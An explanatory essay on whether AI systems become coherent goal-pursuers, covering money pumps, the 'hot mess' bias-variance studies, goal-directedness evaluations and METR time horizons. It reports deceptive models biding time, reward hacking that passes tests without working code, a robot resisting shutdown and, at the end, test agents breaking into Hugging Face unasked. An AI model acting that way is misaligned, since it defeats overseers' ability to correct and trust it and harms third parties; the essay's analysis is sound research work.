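Suppose an agent prefers B to A, C to B, and A to C, and will pay a dollar for each swap to an option it prefers. If it starts with A, three swaps bring it back to A, three dollars poorer. After a hundred rounds it will have lost 300 dollars, having agreed to every trade. No utility function could describe these preferences, because each option would need a higher number than the one before it in the cycle, which would make A's number higher than itself. An agent that ranks the three options consistently may pay for one or two swaps, but it stops when it has its favourite.

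A money pump works only if someone offers an agent with inconsistent preferences a series of trades in the right order, and the agent accepts each one without considering where the series leads. An agent that foresees the later trades might refuse the first.

Shah objects that coherence alone doesn't imply a worrying goal, since every policy maximises some utility function. The agent in the example might want to go round the circle of trades, just as people pay to fly to Paris and pay again to fly home without thinking the airline has cheated them. We can conclude that the agent has made a mistake only if we assume that it cares about what it ends up with and not about the sequence of trades.

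### Preferences with gaps

The philosopher Elliott Thornley makes a different objection, that an agent can avoid such losses without complete preferences. Preferences are complete if, for any two options, the agent prefers one of them or is exactly indifferent between them. A utility function requires complete preferences because it gives every option a number, and any two numbers can be compared.

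Suppose an agent prefers a violin and a dollar to a violin alone. It has no preference between a violin and a bicycle, and still has none if someone adds a dollar to the violin. The agent has a gap in its preferences, because if it were indifferent between the violin and the bicycle, it would prefer the violin and the dollar to the bicycle.

A gap like this seems to make the agent exploitable. It starts with the violin and the dollar, and is willing to swap them for the bicycle. It is then willing to swap the bicycle for the violin alone, which leaves it a dollar poorer with nothing in return.

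The agent can avoid this loss by never accepting something worse than an option it has already given up. When it has the bicycle and someone offers it the plain violin, it refuses because it remembers giving up a violin and a dollar. It doesn't need to decide whether it likes violins more than bicycles. Money pumps therefore don't force an agent to have the complete ranking that a utility function requires.

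The rule has drawbacks, because the agent has to remember what it has turned down and each trade restricts what it may accept later. Once it has swapped the violin and the dollar for the bicycle, it acts as if it preferred the bicycle to a plain violin. After a long series of trades, its choices might look much like those of an agent with a complete ranking. But that ranking would depend on which offers happened to come first, and the agent needn't have started with any single goal.

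### Whether coherence exerts a force

Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, accepts Shah's point that any behaviour could be coherent, but thinks people draw too much from it. Grace argues that coherence arguments can give reason to expect some kinds of behaviour more than others, even if they rule none out. And being able to invent a utility function for a system does not show that the system's own preferences are free of conflict.

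She compares two couples sitting in parked cars. One couple is enjoying a chat, while the other can't agree whether to drive to the mountains or the sea. Both cars are still, but we would expect the second to drive off once the couple settles the argument.

Her machine example is an assistant that buys its owner a gym membership for $5 a week. It then upgrades to a $7 membership that adds morning classes, and finally accepts a discount of $1 a week for using the gym only in the evenings. The owner now pays $6 for a membership worse than the original $5 one. If the assistant prefers better memberships and saving money, but weighs these preferences differently in different comparisons, it has a reason to change by its own standards. It may instead have wanted exactly this sequence of purchases.

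Grace describes three ways in which a reason to have consistent preferences could make systems more consistent. A system might revise its own preferences, its designers or whatever process selects it might favour more consistent versions, or consistent systems might outcompete inconsistent ones.

She also expects the changes to be small, leaving the agent wanting roughly what it wanted before. An agent that values a red ball at anything between ten and fifteen blue balls will probably settle on about twelve. It is unlikely to develop a desire to ride a dolphin or to perform one exact sequence of twitches, although either would be coherent. Because the revised agent wastes less effort, it pursues its aims more forcefully. This is a plausible answer to Shah if the system starts out with ordinary preferences about things like money. Grace calls it a guess and doesn't claim that advanced AI will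 be goal-directed as a result.

The main uncertainty is how strong this push is. Grace points out that humans are still inconsistent after hundreds of thousands of years. The argument also doesn't clearly apply to a system that has nothing like preferences, only tendencies to behave in certain ways. Researchers have begun to measure whether language models have stable preferences.

The force acts on a trained network only if the inconsistency lowers a score that training uses. In reinforcement learning, for example, each attempt might include all three trades from the money pump, with the money left at the end as the reward. Going round the circle would score −3 and refusing every trade would score 0, so training would make refusal more likely. If each attempt instead included only one trade, and human judges approved of each swap on its own, training would reinforce the cycle because the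 judges would never see the total loss.

Something also has to be able to make the change. Gradient descent can make it during training, though it may find a local repair, such as refusing the third trade, that leaves the network's other conflicts in place. After training, developers usually keep the parameters fixed. A language model might detect a conflict in its written reasoning and act differently for the rest of the task, but a new conversation would start from the same parameters. A lasting change would require the developers to retrain the model, or the model to have some way of influencing its own training or its successor's.

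Chess has a clear objective, and the chess engine Leela was trained directly towards good moves, yet its look-ahead still conflicts with its tendency to play safe. Training is therefore not guaranteed to remove incoherence that lowers reward, especially when the situations where it does so are rare.

Reinforcement learning on long tasks should have more effect, because inconsistent behaviour can lower the agent's reward within a single attempt. A programming agent that adds a function, removes it and adds it again wastes time and may fail the tests, so training should discourage the habit. But if one task rewards the agent for making a program faster and another for making it shorter, it can do well at both without deciding how many extra lines of code a gain in speed is worth. The agent would face pressure to make its preferences consistent across tasks only if developers, customers or competitors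 put agents with that kind of inconsistency at a disadvantage.

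## Whether more capable models fail less consistently

If becoming more capable made AI systems more coherent, weak systems would fail in scattered ways, while strong ones would fail mostly by reliably bringing about something other than what people wanted. Sohl-Dickstein looked for this pattern in 2023 by asking people for their opinions, and in 2026 he and his co-authors looked for it in language models.

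### A survey of intelligence and coherence

He wrote that the usual worry about misaligned AI assumes a superintelligent system would be "supercoherent", meaning that it would pursue its goal far more consistently than any person or institution does. He doubted this because humans seem to be the most intelligent animals, yet their goals conflict and change, and they often undermine themselves. His "hot mess theory" is that more intelligent agents tend to behave less coherently.

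To test the theory, he recruited 14 people he knew, all of whom had or were working towards a PhD, and did not tell them his hypothesis. Four of them listed machine-learning models, non-human organisms, well-known people and institutions, which gave 60 entities. Five people, including one of those four, ranked all 60 by intelligence, and the remaining six ranked them by coherence.

The instructions for judging intelligence asked about capability, regardless of how well the entity uses it. The instructions for judging coherence contained three questions, which he intended as versions of one:

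- How well can one explain the entity's behaviour as an attempt to optimise a single fixed utility function?
- How well does its behaviour fit a consistent set of goals?
- To what degree is it "not a hot mess of self-undermining behavior"?

Judged intelligence correlated negatively with judged coherence among living creatures, organisations and machine-learning models separately. At the same judged intelligence, raters considered machine-learning models far less coherent than living creatures.

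The raters largely agreed about intelligence, but their rankings for coherence differed widely, and Sohl-Dickstein suspected that they had understood the instructions differently. A comment on *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case* suggests that they could have, because the first two questions bring to mind an agent that wants something specific, whereas the last is about whether an agent's parts work against each other. A woman who splits her time between beekeeping, chess and local politics would do badly on the first two questions, even though these interests don't conflict. A man who keeps making and breaking the same resolution would do badly on the last, however simple his goal is. The survey would therefore give the same result if more intelligent entities had more varied goals but were no more self-defeating.

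Sohl-Dickstein himself suggested that a crow may seem less coherent than a sea anemone only because people understand fewer of its actions. He also pointed out that an entity could become less coherent and still get better at achieving its objectives, because its effectiveness is roughly its total capability multiplied by the fraction it applies coherently. For example, a system with 100 units of capability that applies 80% of them coherently has 80 effective units. One with 1,000 units that applies only 30% coherently has 300, so it would be the more dangerous opponent.

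This is why *Notes on the hot mess theory of AI misalignment* calls the survey weak evidence against an AI catastrophe, and proposes asking how much a system influences its environment. A commenter on *The hot mess theory of AI misalignment* denied that researchers who worry about AI mostly expect it to be more coherent than people. The commenter was planning for AI systems about as messy as humans, at least at first.

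Sohl-Dickstein called the survey a pilot experiment and its results suggestive. The survey records what 11 raters with similar backgrounds believed about 60 entities, so it is better evidence about how researchers use the word "coherent" than about how AI systems behave.

### Splitting errors into bias and variance

In a footnote to the survey, he restated his theory in terms that researchers can measure. A language model draws its tokens at random, so its answers to the same question can differ from one attempt to the next. Bias is the distance between the average answer and the right one, and variance is how widely the attempts scatter around their own average. Hägele and colleagues used the standard formula for combining them:

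error = bias² + variance

error-incoherence = variance ÷ error

Suppose the right answer is 10. A model that always answers 12 has a bias of 2 and no variance, so its mean squared error is 4 and its error-incoherence is 0%. A model that answers 8 half the time and 12 the other half is right on average, so its bias is zero. Its variance is 4, so its mean squared error is also 4, but its error-incoherence is 100%.

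Hägele and colleagues represent each answer to a multiple-choice question as a list of numbers, one for each option. The right answer has a 1 for the correct option and 0 for the others. For their main charts, they measure the distance between these lists using the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a quantity from information theory. They found the same patterns with squared distances.

They tested Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and several sizes of the Qwen3 model, which were leading or widely used models in the summer of 2025. The tasks were:

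- GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions with multiple-choice answers
- MMLU, a multiple-choice test from which they took 100 questions in each of 57 subjects
- SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 faults in real software, where automatic tests check the model's repair
- questions about safety, such as whether the model would mind being disconnected or accept changes to its training objective

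Each model attempted each question or repair at least 30 times. For the science and general-knowledge questions, the 30 attempts used ten different sets of worked examples in the prompt, three times each. A check with 100 attempts per question showed that averages over a whole test stabilise after about 30 attempts, although figures for single questions may not.

On the main GPQA test, the models had to give a probability for each option, so an uncertain model could report the same probabilities on each attempt instead of guessing different answers. The method assumes that every answer key is correct. A wrong key would make a model that answers correctly look consistently wrong and add to its measured bias.

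### Longer reasoning

Hägele and colleagues found higher error-incoherence where models had reasoned longer or taken more actions. This held in every model and task they measured, and they call it their most robust finding. When they asked Sonnet 4 a safety question about being disconnected, it switched between two opposite answers on almost every attempt. However, they chose this question because its variance was among the highest.

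Models might reason for longer simply because a question is hard. To allow for this, Hägele and colleagues split the attempts at each GPQA question into a shorter and a longer half at the median length. Accuracy was almost the same in both halves, but error-incoherence was much higher in the longer half. Splitting the software repairs by number of actions gave a similar result.

Raising the reasoning budget, a setting that controls how long a model may think, improved accuracy on GPQA and slightly reduced error-incoherence for every model except Sonnet 4. So a large budget doesn't seem to cause scattered errors, which are instead associated with attempts that run unusually long for the question.

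*Another short critique of the Anthropic hot mess paper* accepts the correlation but suggests that it comes from the questions rather than the models. For many questions, a short plausible argument may support only one or two of the four options, while a long one could support any of them. Long attempts would then produce more varied answers, whichever model made them. This is a good objection to treating the result as a discovery about how models think. It matters less for predicting how models will fail, because long tasks outside the laboratory probably also offer more ways to go wrong.

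A commenter on *Anthropic’s “Hot Mess” paper overstates its case* thought the result trivially obvious, because harder tasks cause more mistakes and mistakes are variance. The arithmetic for SWE-bench doesn't bear this out. Suppose a software test fails in a fraction p of attempts. If a pass counts as 1 and a failure as 0, then:

- bias² = p²
- variance = p(1 − p)
- error = p
- error-incoherence = 1 − p

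If the failure rate on every test rises from 10% to 30%, error-incoherence falls from 90% to 70%. More frequent mistakes can therefore lower the measure, so its rise on longer tasks needs another explanation.

Hägele and colleagues suggest that variance builds up along a sequence of actions unless something corrects it. Suppose each step adds a random error with a variance of 1. Without correction, the variance after 100 steps is 100. If the system removes half of its deviation at every step, as in the heating example of negative feedback, the variance never rises above 4/3. Whether errors accumulate therefore depends on whether the agent can notice and undo them. For example, an agent repairing a program can run the tests and try again, but it can't take back an email it has sent to the wrong customer.

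Averaging several attempts is another form of correction. The average of E independent attempts has the same bias as a single attempt and 1/E of the variance. Hägele and colleagues confirmed this by collecting 320 answers from o4-mini to each GPQA question and averaging them in groups of up to 32. For example, a model with a bias² of 0.10 and a variance of 0.20 has an error-incoherence of 67%. Averaging 32 attempts reduces the variance to about 0.006 and the error-incoherence to 6%, without changing the model. Error-incoherence therefore depends on how people use a model as well as on the model itself. Hägele and colleagues note that averaging is impractical for most actions in the world, since an agent usually can't go back and act again from the same starting point.

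### Larger models

The results for model size are less clear. Hägele and colleagues grouped MMLU questions by how long the 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 model reasoned about them, then compared Qwen3 models of different sizes. Larger models' errors were more consistent on the questions that needed the least reasoning, but somewhat less consistent on those that needed the most.

Larger models had less bias and less variance on both easy and hard questions. Bias fell at about the same rate for both, but variance fell much more slowly for hard questions. In a made-up example, a larger model might reduce bias² on hard questions from 0.40 to 0.20 and variance from 0.20 to 0.15. Total error would fall from 0.60 to 0.35, while error-incoherence would rise from 33% to 43%. The larger model would be more accurate and more consistent from one attempt to the next, but variance would make up a larger share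 of its remaining error.

This is also why error-incoherence can rise while models complete longer tasks, which is how AI companies often measure progress. Error-incoherence doesn't depend on a model's total error, which affects how long a task the model can complete. This answers one reader's objection that such progress made the idea of growing incoherence ridiculous.

*Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case* objects to how the paper's abstract presents these results. The abstract describes larger models as more incoherent "in several settings", but according to the critic, consistency stayed the same or increased with size in most of the experiments. For Gemma3 models with between 1 and 27 billion parameters, error-incoherence fell with size in four of the five groups of questions and rose slightly only in the hardest. The critic thought the increases for Qwen3 looked like noise.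 Error-incoherence also increased among Anthropic's models, with Claude Opus 4 making less consistent errors than Sonnet 4 on questions about the model's survival instinct.

Sohl-Dickstein replied that two of the paper's three comparisons show a robust positive relationship between intelligence and error-incoherence. But one of those is his own 2023 survey, and the other is an experiment on very small networks that imitate an optimiser. The third, the only one to test real language models, gave mixed results. The data do support his more modest conclusion that making models more intelligent doesn't consistently reduce the incoherence of their errors on a fixed task. This is evidence against the view that size alone makes a model's errors steadily more systematic, but it doesn't establish the opposite trend.

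### Training networks to imitate an optimiser

Hägele and colleagues experimented on small networks to find out whether a model learns the right objective before it learns to pursue an objective reliably. They used a quadratic loss like the one in the ten-room building example, but with four numbers instead of ten temperatures. The loss curved 50 times more steeply in one direction than in another, which makes a direct path to the minimum harder to find.

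An ordinary program produced the training data by starting from 20,000 random points and taking 4,096 steps from each, always moving 0.005 in the direction of steepest descent. This gave about 80 million pairs of a position and the correct next step. The researchers then trained transformers, the type of network behind most language models, to write out the next step digit by digit. The networks had between 47,000 and 5 million parameters. The largest was thousands of times smaller than the 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 model.

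Hägele and colleagues tested each network from 4,096 starting points, letting it take 2,048 steps from each. Every step began where the previous one had ended, so mistakes could add up. Small networks soon strayed and came to rest in the wrong place, while larger ones stayed on the correct path for longer. As the networks grew, bias fell much faster than variance. The researchers concluded that networks learn the correct objective sooner than they learn to carry out long sequences of steps reliably.

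The critic replied that the small networks' bias came from a lack of ability, which isn't the same as a tendency to pursue something else. A network that stops in the wrong place because it predicts digits badly doesn't resemble an AI system with a harmful goal. Sohl-Dickstein found this distinction confusing, because a lack of ability can itself cause a tendency. Pushing the network away from its resting place and checking whether it returns could make the distinction clearer. If it returned to the same wrong point from many directions, it would be an optimising system in Flint's sense, with the wrong target, whatever the cause. If it stopped somewhere new each time, "wrong goal" would be a poor description.

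The experiment is also limited because its training data contained only one objective, so it didn't test which goal the networks would learn when several fit the data equally well. In Hubinger and colleagues' maze, more than one goal did fit, because every door the agent saw in training was red. The networks also practised only on positions from the correct program's paths, so they never had to recover from their own mistakes, whereas a model in reinforcement learning does. This probably made long sequences harder for them than necessary.

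Variance also seems to mean something different here, because the networks always output their most probable digit. A second run from the same point would have followed the same path, so the variance must come from differences between starting points. Suppose a network approaches the minimum from every side but always stops 0.1 short of it. Its end points are centred on the minimum, so its bias is zero and all of its error counts as variance, even though it makes the same mistake every time.

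A commenter who defended the paper argued that the result is still broadly evidence that networks learn the right target first, and that the critic hadn't addressed this. That seems fair for a task with a single target, but the result is very weak evidence about models that could learn any of several goals.

### What a high score means

The critic's main complaint was about the word "incoherence". In ordinary language, an incoherent agent is one whose actions serve no consistent purpose. The paper's measure is a ratio between two kinds of error, and a high value is compatible with very little error of either kind. Compare two invented models:

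| | Bias² | Variance | Total error | Error-incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.40 | 25% |
| Model B | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.05 | 80% |

Model B's errors are more "incoherent", although its systematic error is thirty times smaller than Model A's and its attempts also vary less. Anyone who wanted a reliable system would choose Model B, including someone who wanted it to carry out a harmful plan, if each model did as well at that task as at this one.

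The critic gave a more extreme example, with a variance of 0.001 and a bias of 0.000001, and asked why such a model should reassure anybody. Sohl-Dickstein answered that this would be a much better position to be in, because if the model pursued a goal that nobody had trained into it, its copies wouldn't all pursue the same one, or pursue it for very long. He added that this doesn't apply to a harmful goal that people had trained into the model.

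His answer assumes that a consistent wrong goal would appear as bias, but the measure counts it as bias only if the model pursues it on most attempts. If a model answers a question correctly in 90% of attempts and gives the same wrong answer in the other 10%, its error-incoherence, using squared distances, is 90%. If the failures were spread evenly over ten different wrong answers, the figure would be 94.5%. The scores are close even though the argument depends on the difference between failing in one way and failing in ten. On SWE-bench, where a test can only pass or fail, the scores would be identical. A model that sabotaged the same feature in one repair out of ten would therefore score as if its errors were mostly random.

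The measure can also misclassify useful randomness. The best strategy in rock, paper, scissors is to choose at random, because a player who always chooses rock is perfectly consistent but easy to beat. A commenter made this point about games in general, and added that a language model without any variance would be largely useless for creative writing. The objection is weak against the paper's own tests, where each question has a right answer.

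Deception is a harder case. The critic said the paper assumes away models that behave well in tests because they are waiting for a chance to act on another goal. Sohl-Dickstein disagreed, since such a model would consistently achieve an outcome people don't want, which is what bias means. He is right about a model that has begun to act on its goal. But the critic was talking about the period before that, when the only measurable errors would be ordinary mistakes. Nobody could work out what the model was waiting to do from how those mistakes divide into bias and variance.

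The most careful defence came from the commenter who had also defended the synthetic experiment. Many arguments for AI risk assume that a model's abilities will carry over to new situations better than the goals its developers intended. If so, a capable model with the wrong goal should fail consistently, because it will competently pursue the same goal each time. A video game agent failed this way after it learned to run to the right when its developers wanted it to collect a coin. Errors with high variance and low bias are therefore some evidence against this assumption. The commenter thought a well-calibrated account would call them "extremely weak evidence" about much more capable AI, which seems about right.

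### The reply and the revisions

The paper's authors replied to the critic twice. In a short early comment, one of them agreed that the word "coherence" had caused a lot of confusion and offered "cross-sample error-consistency" as a more precise name. This author listed two other kinds of coherence that they hadn't studied: how few errors a model makes, and whether the errors within a single attempt resemble one another. The author also conceded that some of the writing overstated what the results imply for the safety of superintelligent systems.

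Sohl-Dickstein later wrote that they had put the blog post together much more hastily than the paper, that parts of it were "sloppy", and that this was his fault. He rejected the criticism of the paper itself. He argued that trends measured on small machine learning systems often hold for much larger ones, so he trusts such measurements more than thought experiments about superintelligence. This preference is reasonable in general, but it works only where there is a clear trend to extend. The paper shows a clear trend for the length of reasoning but not for the size of language models.

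The critic had quoted long passages of the original post, so one can compare them with the version that Hägele and colleagues published afterwards:

| | First version | Revised version |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the measure | "incoherence" | Mostly "error incoherence" |
| Results as a sign that AI failures may look like industrial accidents | "evidence" | "a piece of evidence" |
| Where variance dominates | "complex tasks" | "long tasks" |
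| What larger size doesn't imply | "supercoherence" | more coherent errors |
| Last of the four implications | Unpredictable AI is still dangerous | The method needs well-defined targets, which limits what it can measure about hidden or open-ended goals |

The limitation in the last row is important because the danger argument is about open-ended goals, while the experiments used exam questions, software tests and a mathematical function, where the right outcome is known in advance. Hägele and colleagues did run one test that was more open-ended. They removed the options from the safety questions, used another model to turn each written answer into a point in space, and measured how widely the points scattered. The scatter generally grew with longer reasoning. However, this test can't separate bias from variance, because bias can't be measured without a right answer.

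The revisions fixed much of the wording but left the conclusion in place. The post still claims that the number of constraints on an optimiser often grows exponentially, and still gives the example of an AI that means to run a nuclear power plant but gets distracted by French poetry. The paper's abstract now uses "error-incoherence", although Hägele and colleagues' abstract on the conference website still has "incoherence". The revised abstract also keeps the statement about larger models in several settings, and it predicts that AI systems will be less likely to pursue a misaligned goal consistently.

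### When the training goal itself is wrong

Hägele and colleagues included a warning that limits this conclusion more than any of the critic's objections does. They divided bias into two parts:

bias = bias from missing the training objective + bias in the training objective itself

Bias has two parts. The first is how far the model's average behaviour is from what its training rewarded, and the second is how far the rewarded behaviour is from what the developers wanted. For example, developers may want a program that works but reward the model whenever the program passes its tests. A model that learns to recognise the tests and print the expected results is heavily biased relative to what the developers wanted, even though it has no bias relative to its training objective.

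As models become more capable, they get closer to their training objective and their attempts vary less, but neither change corrects a mistake in the objective. Suppose the objective itself contributes a constant bias of 0.2:

| | Bias from missing the objective | Bias in the objective | Variance | Total error | Error-incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weaker model | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.66 | 45% |
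| Stronger model | 0.01 | 0.20 | 0.01 | 0.05 | 18% |

The numbers are invented, but the direction follows from the formula. When the training objective is slightly wrong and everything else improves, the remaining errors become more systematic. Hägele and colleagues worried that the mistake in the objective would then dominate the remaining errors. They believed their tasks had no serious mistakes of this kind, so their experiments couldn't detect the effect.

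They therefore recommend paying relatively more attention to badly specified training goals and to reward hacking, where a model earns reward in ways its developers didn't intend. This advice fits their results, but it also means the results do little to counter the original argument for danger, which doesn't depend on a goal that nobody trained. Omohundro's chess robot, for example, resists being switched off while pursuing exactly the goal its designers gave it.

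## How far current AI systems pursue goals over long tasks

A language model may fail at a task because it lacks the ability or because it doesn't use the ability it has. The experiments with exam questions and software repairs couldn't distinguish between these explanations. The difference matters for the danger argument because a capable system that gives up easily is less likely to pursue any goal past obstacles, whether or not people gave it that goal.

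### Whether models use the abilities they have

Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, define goal-directedness as the "propensity to use available resources and capabilities to achieve a given goal". Their measure is:

GD = (actual score − random score) ÷ (score with full use of abilities − random score)

Each score is an average over many attempts. A model scores 1 if it makes full use of its abilities and 0 if it does no better than choosing actions at random. A weak model can therefore still score 1, whereas a measure such as MEG rates a less capable system as less goal-directed even when it makes full use of its abilities.

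Suppose a model has to build the tallest possible tower from two of four blocks. Two random blocks give a tower of 15 cm on average. If the model measured the blocks as carefully as it does when measuring is its only task, its towers would average 16.8 cm, but they actually average 16.2 cm. Its goal-directedness is therefore (16.2 − 15) ÷ (16.8 − 15), or 0.67.

To estimate the score with full use of abilities, Everitt and colleagues tested each model on the separate parts of a task and simulated how well it would do if it performed every part equally well in the whole. They used four tasks, each with three to five blocks:

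- Information gathering: build the tallest two-block tower, using measurements that contain random errors.
- Cognitive effort: given the heights, divide the blocks into two towers that are as equal as possible.
- Plan and execute: work out the same division and then build it, while some actions go wrong at random and irrelevant passages from Wikipedia interrupt the work.
- Combined: do all of this without being told the heights.

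Most of the eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic scored below 1, the score for full goal-directedness. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest, and the results don't rule out that these two were fully goal-directed. Several models used their abilities fully on the cognitive-effort task but not on the others.

The most common failing was to take too few measurements. Every model measured each block fewer times when measuring was part of a larger task than when it was the only task. Gemini 1.5 Pro wrote that it should probably measure each block several times, but then measured each only once. The typical error in a measurement is a tenth of the block's height, so with one measurement each, a model would rank blocks of 8 and 8.5 cm correctly only about two thirds of the time, compared with 90% for nine measurements each.

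The models ranked in roughly the same order on all four tasks, and the order was mostly the same when Everitt and colleagues measured how persistently the models rebuilt a tower that kept falling down. Telling a model to "really go for it" helped only somewhat. The researchers take the consistent ranking as a sign that goal-directedness depends partly on the model and not just on the task. That is plausible, though all the tasks involved stacking blocks.

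The tests date from March and April 2025, and developers have since replaced all of these models with much more capable ones. The study also left out models that reason at length before acting, because they often invented the environment's replies. Its scores are therefore a poor guide to current systems, but the distinction between having an ability and using it is still valuable. The study measured only how far models pursue the goal in the prompt, and Everitt and colleagues acknowledge another possible explanation for a low score. Developers may have trained a model to finish quickly and keep its answers short, so a model that stops measuring early may be pursuing those goals instead.

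### Looking inside an agent that walks through mazes

Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, combined behavioural tests with probes of a model's internal activity. They asked GPT-OSS-20B, a fairly small OpenAI model, to move to a goal square on grids from 7 by 7 to 15 by 15. The model could see the whole grid, so hidden walls couldn't explain a wrong move.

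On average, 97% of the model's moves were the best available on the smallest grids and 79% on the largest. It made no wrong moves in open grids, but a third of its moves were wrong in the most maze-like ones. Rotating or reflecting a grid, or swapping the start with the goal, made no significant difference, which suggests that the model was responding to where the goal was rather than to familiar layouts.

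When a locked door blocked the way, the model fetched the key and reached the goal in every run. But when Arghal and colleagues removed the door and left the key, the model still picked up the key in 17% of runs, and three quarters of its wrong moves were towards the key. The researchers conjecture that training taught the model to associate keys with progress in games, and that this association competes with the instruction. If so, the model has a slight tendency of its own, though one that falls well short of a lasting aim.

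The probes recovered a rough map of the grid from the model's internal activity. They classified about 70 to 75% of squares correctly and usually placed the goal within two squares of its true position. On average, 58% of the model's wrong moves made sense on this map. Arghal and colleagues conclude that many failures come from an imprecise picture of the grid rather than a lack of goal-directedness.

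The conclusion is reasonable, but the figure needs to be compared with chance. In an open grid, two of the four directions often lead closer to the goal, so many wrong moves would fit even an inaccurate map by chance. Overall, the model's moves fitted the true grid slightly better than they fitted the recovered map.

Another probe predicted the model's next five moves from its activity just before it began reasoning. All five were correct in 7.3% of cases, compared with 0.1% for random guessing, which is weak evidence of a plan. Altering the model's activity in a single layer did not change its behaviour, so the researchers haven't established that the map or the plan causes its moves.

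### Whether models have stable preferences

Both of these studies gave the model its goal. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika and colleagues (2025) looked for preferences not given in the prompt. They repeatedly asked models which of two described outcomes they preferred, and fitted a utility function to the answers. Larger models' answers fitted the function better and contained fewer cycles like the one in the money pump.

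Cycles are a useful check because a model that answered at random would produce them a quarter of the time. Three outcomes form three pairs, so there are eight possible sets of answers, and two of them are cycles.

Critics object that the method forces a choice where a model might have no preference, and that the order or wording of the options can affect the answer. Consistent answers also don't show that a model would act on them. A system that always chose the outcome whose description came first in the alphabet would never give cyclic preferences, but it wouldn't do anything to bring that outcome about. Mazeika and colleagues' result gives some support to Grace's suggestion that capable systems will have more consistent preferences. However, it concerns what models choose when asked, and long tasks are a better test of what they pursue.

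### How long a task models can complete

The best-known measure of performance on long tasks comes from METR, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities. It describes the method in METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. Skilled people carry out tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and METR records how long they take. AI agents then attempt each task six times, and an automatic check usually decides whether they succeeded. METR fits a curve that relates an agent's chance of success to the time t that a person needs:

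P(success) = 1 ÷ (1 + (t ÷ h)ᵇ)

The number b determines how quickly the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, that chance is one half, so h is the agent's 50% time horizon. The horizon measures how hard the tasks are, not how long the agent works. Agents are usually several times faster than people on tasks they complete.

According to METR's original paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, OpenAI's o3 had a 50% horizon of about 110 minutes, and the best models' horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019. With a larger set of tasks, METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) gave a doubling time of 131 days for the period since 2023. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* lists later values from METR's data file, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets:

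| Model | Release | 50% horizon | 80% horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 4.9 hours (2.7–10.4) | 49 minutes (21–105) |
| GPT-5.2 | December 2025 | 5.9 hours (3.3–13.6) | 66 minutes (32–132) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12.0 hours (5.3–60.6) | 70 minutes (27–170) |

The intervals are wide, especially for the longest horizon. In May 2026, when METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its existing tasks.

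METR's November 2026 update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), includes much longer tasks and more open-ended ones (Newsroom America, *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks*, 2026). Some abilities were still improving exponentially, but models did worse on work that required judgement. In one task, models had to design new tests of AI systems, and METR's staff considered none of the designs useful.

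Equal steps on METR's time-horizon chart don't always represent equal progress. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed results for 26 AI systems on 228 tasks and found that tasks lasting between 2 and 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI. Raising the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 minutes is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

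Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that METR's chart greatly overstates what AI can do in real work. He draws on data from inside OpenAI and Google, where tasks are messier than METR's and the horizons much shorter. At 80% success, he writes, OpenAI's internal horizon grew far more slowly between June and October 2026 than extrapolations of METR's chart predicted. METR also warns that its tasks are cleaner than most jobs and that agents do worse on messy ones. The horizon is therefore good evidence of how well AI handles long, well-defined computer tasks, but much weaker evidence of how well it pursues goals when success is hard to check.

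### What success at long tasks requires

An agent needs to repair its mistakes to complete long tasks reliably, even if it rarely makes them. Suppose it has a 1% chance of making a mistake at each step, and any unrepaired mistake ruins the task. If it repairs none, it will complete 37% of tasks with 100 steps, but only about one in 23,000 with 1,000 steps. If it notices and repairs nine out of ten mistakes, these figures rise to 90% and 37%. Repairing mistakes therefore lets it complete tasks about ten times as long at the same success rate, even though it makes mistakes just as often.

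METR's original paper attributes the growth in horizons mainly to models becoming more reliable and adapting better to mistakes, together with better reasoning and tool use. In Flint's terms, longer horizons suggest that an agent and the files it works on can now recover from more kinds of disturbance over more steps.

Accumulated mistakes explain only some failures. If they explained all of them, and the risk were the same at every step, the 80% horizon would be about a third of the 50% horizon, since log 0.8 ÷ log 0.5 is 0.32. For Claude Opus 4.6 it is about a tenth. Some tasks must therefore be much harder for the model than others that take people equally long. METR found this with GPT-5, whose 50% horizon was about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it succeeded every time at about a third, failed every time at another third, and had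 mixed results on the rest. Many of its failures were repeatable, as one would expect if it lacked an ability the task required, although it may have failed differently each time.

A long time horizon shows that an agent is competent at goals it is assigned. METR chooses the task and defines success, and the agent can work towards one outcome in one run and the opposite in the next. Like the agents in Richens and colleagues' theorem, it doesn't need a goal that lasts beyond the task.

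### The agents that attacked Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, although nobody had asked them to. For *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) examined about 1,300 records of agents' actions and written reasoning. Two of the investigators work for METR, and the third works for Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation.

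OpenAI had started tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a test of computer-security skills. Each agent had to use one particular flaw in a program to obtain a "flag", a piece of data that proves success. Under the instructions, an agent would fail if it used any other method. But an estimated 30 to 40% of the tasks were unintentionally impossible, because the specified flaw didn't give access to the flag.

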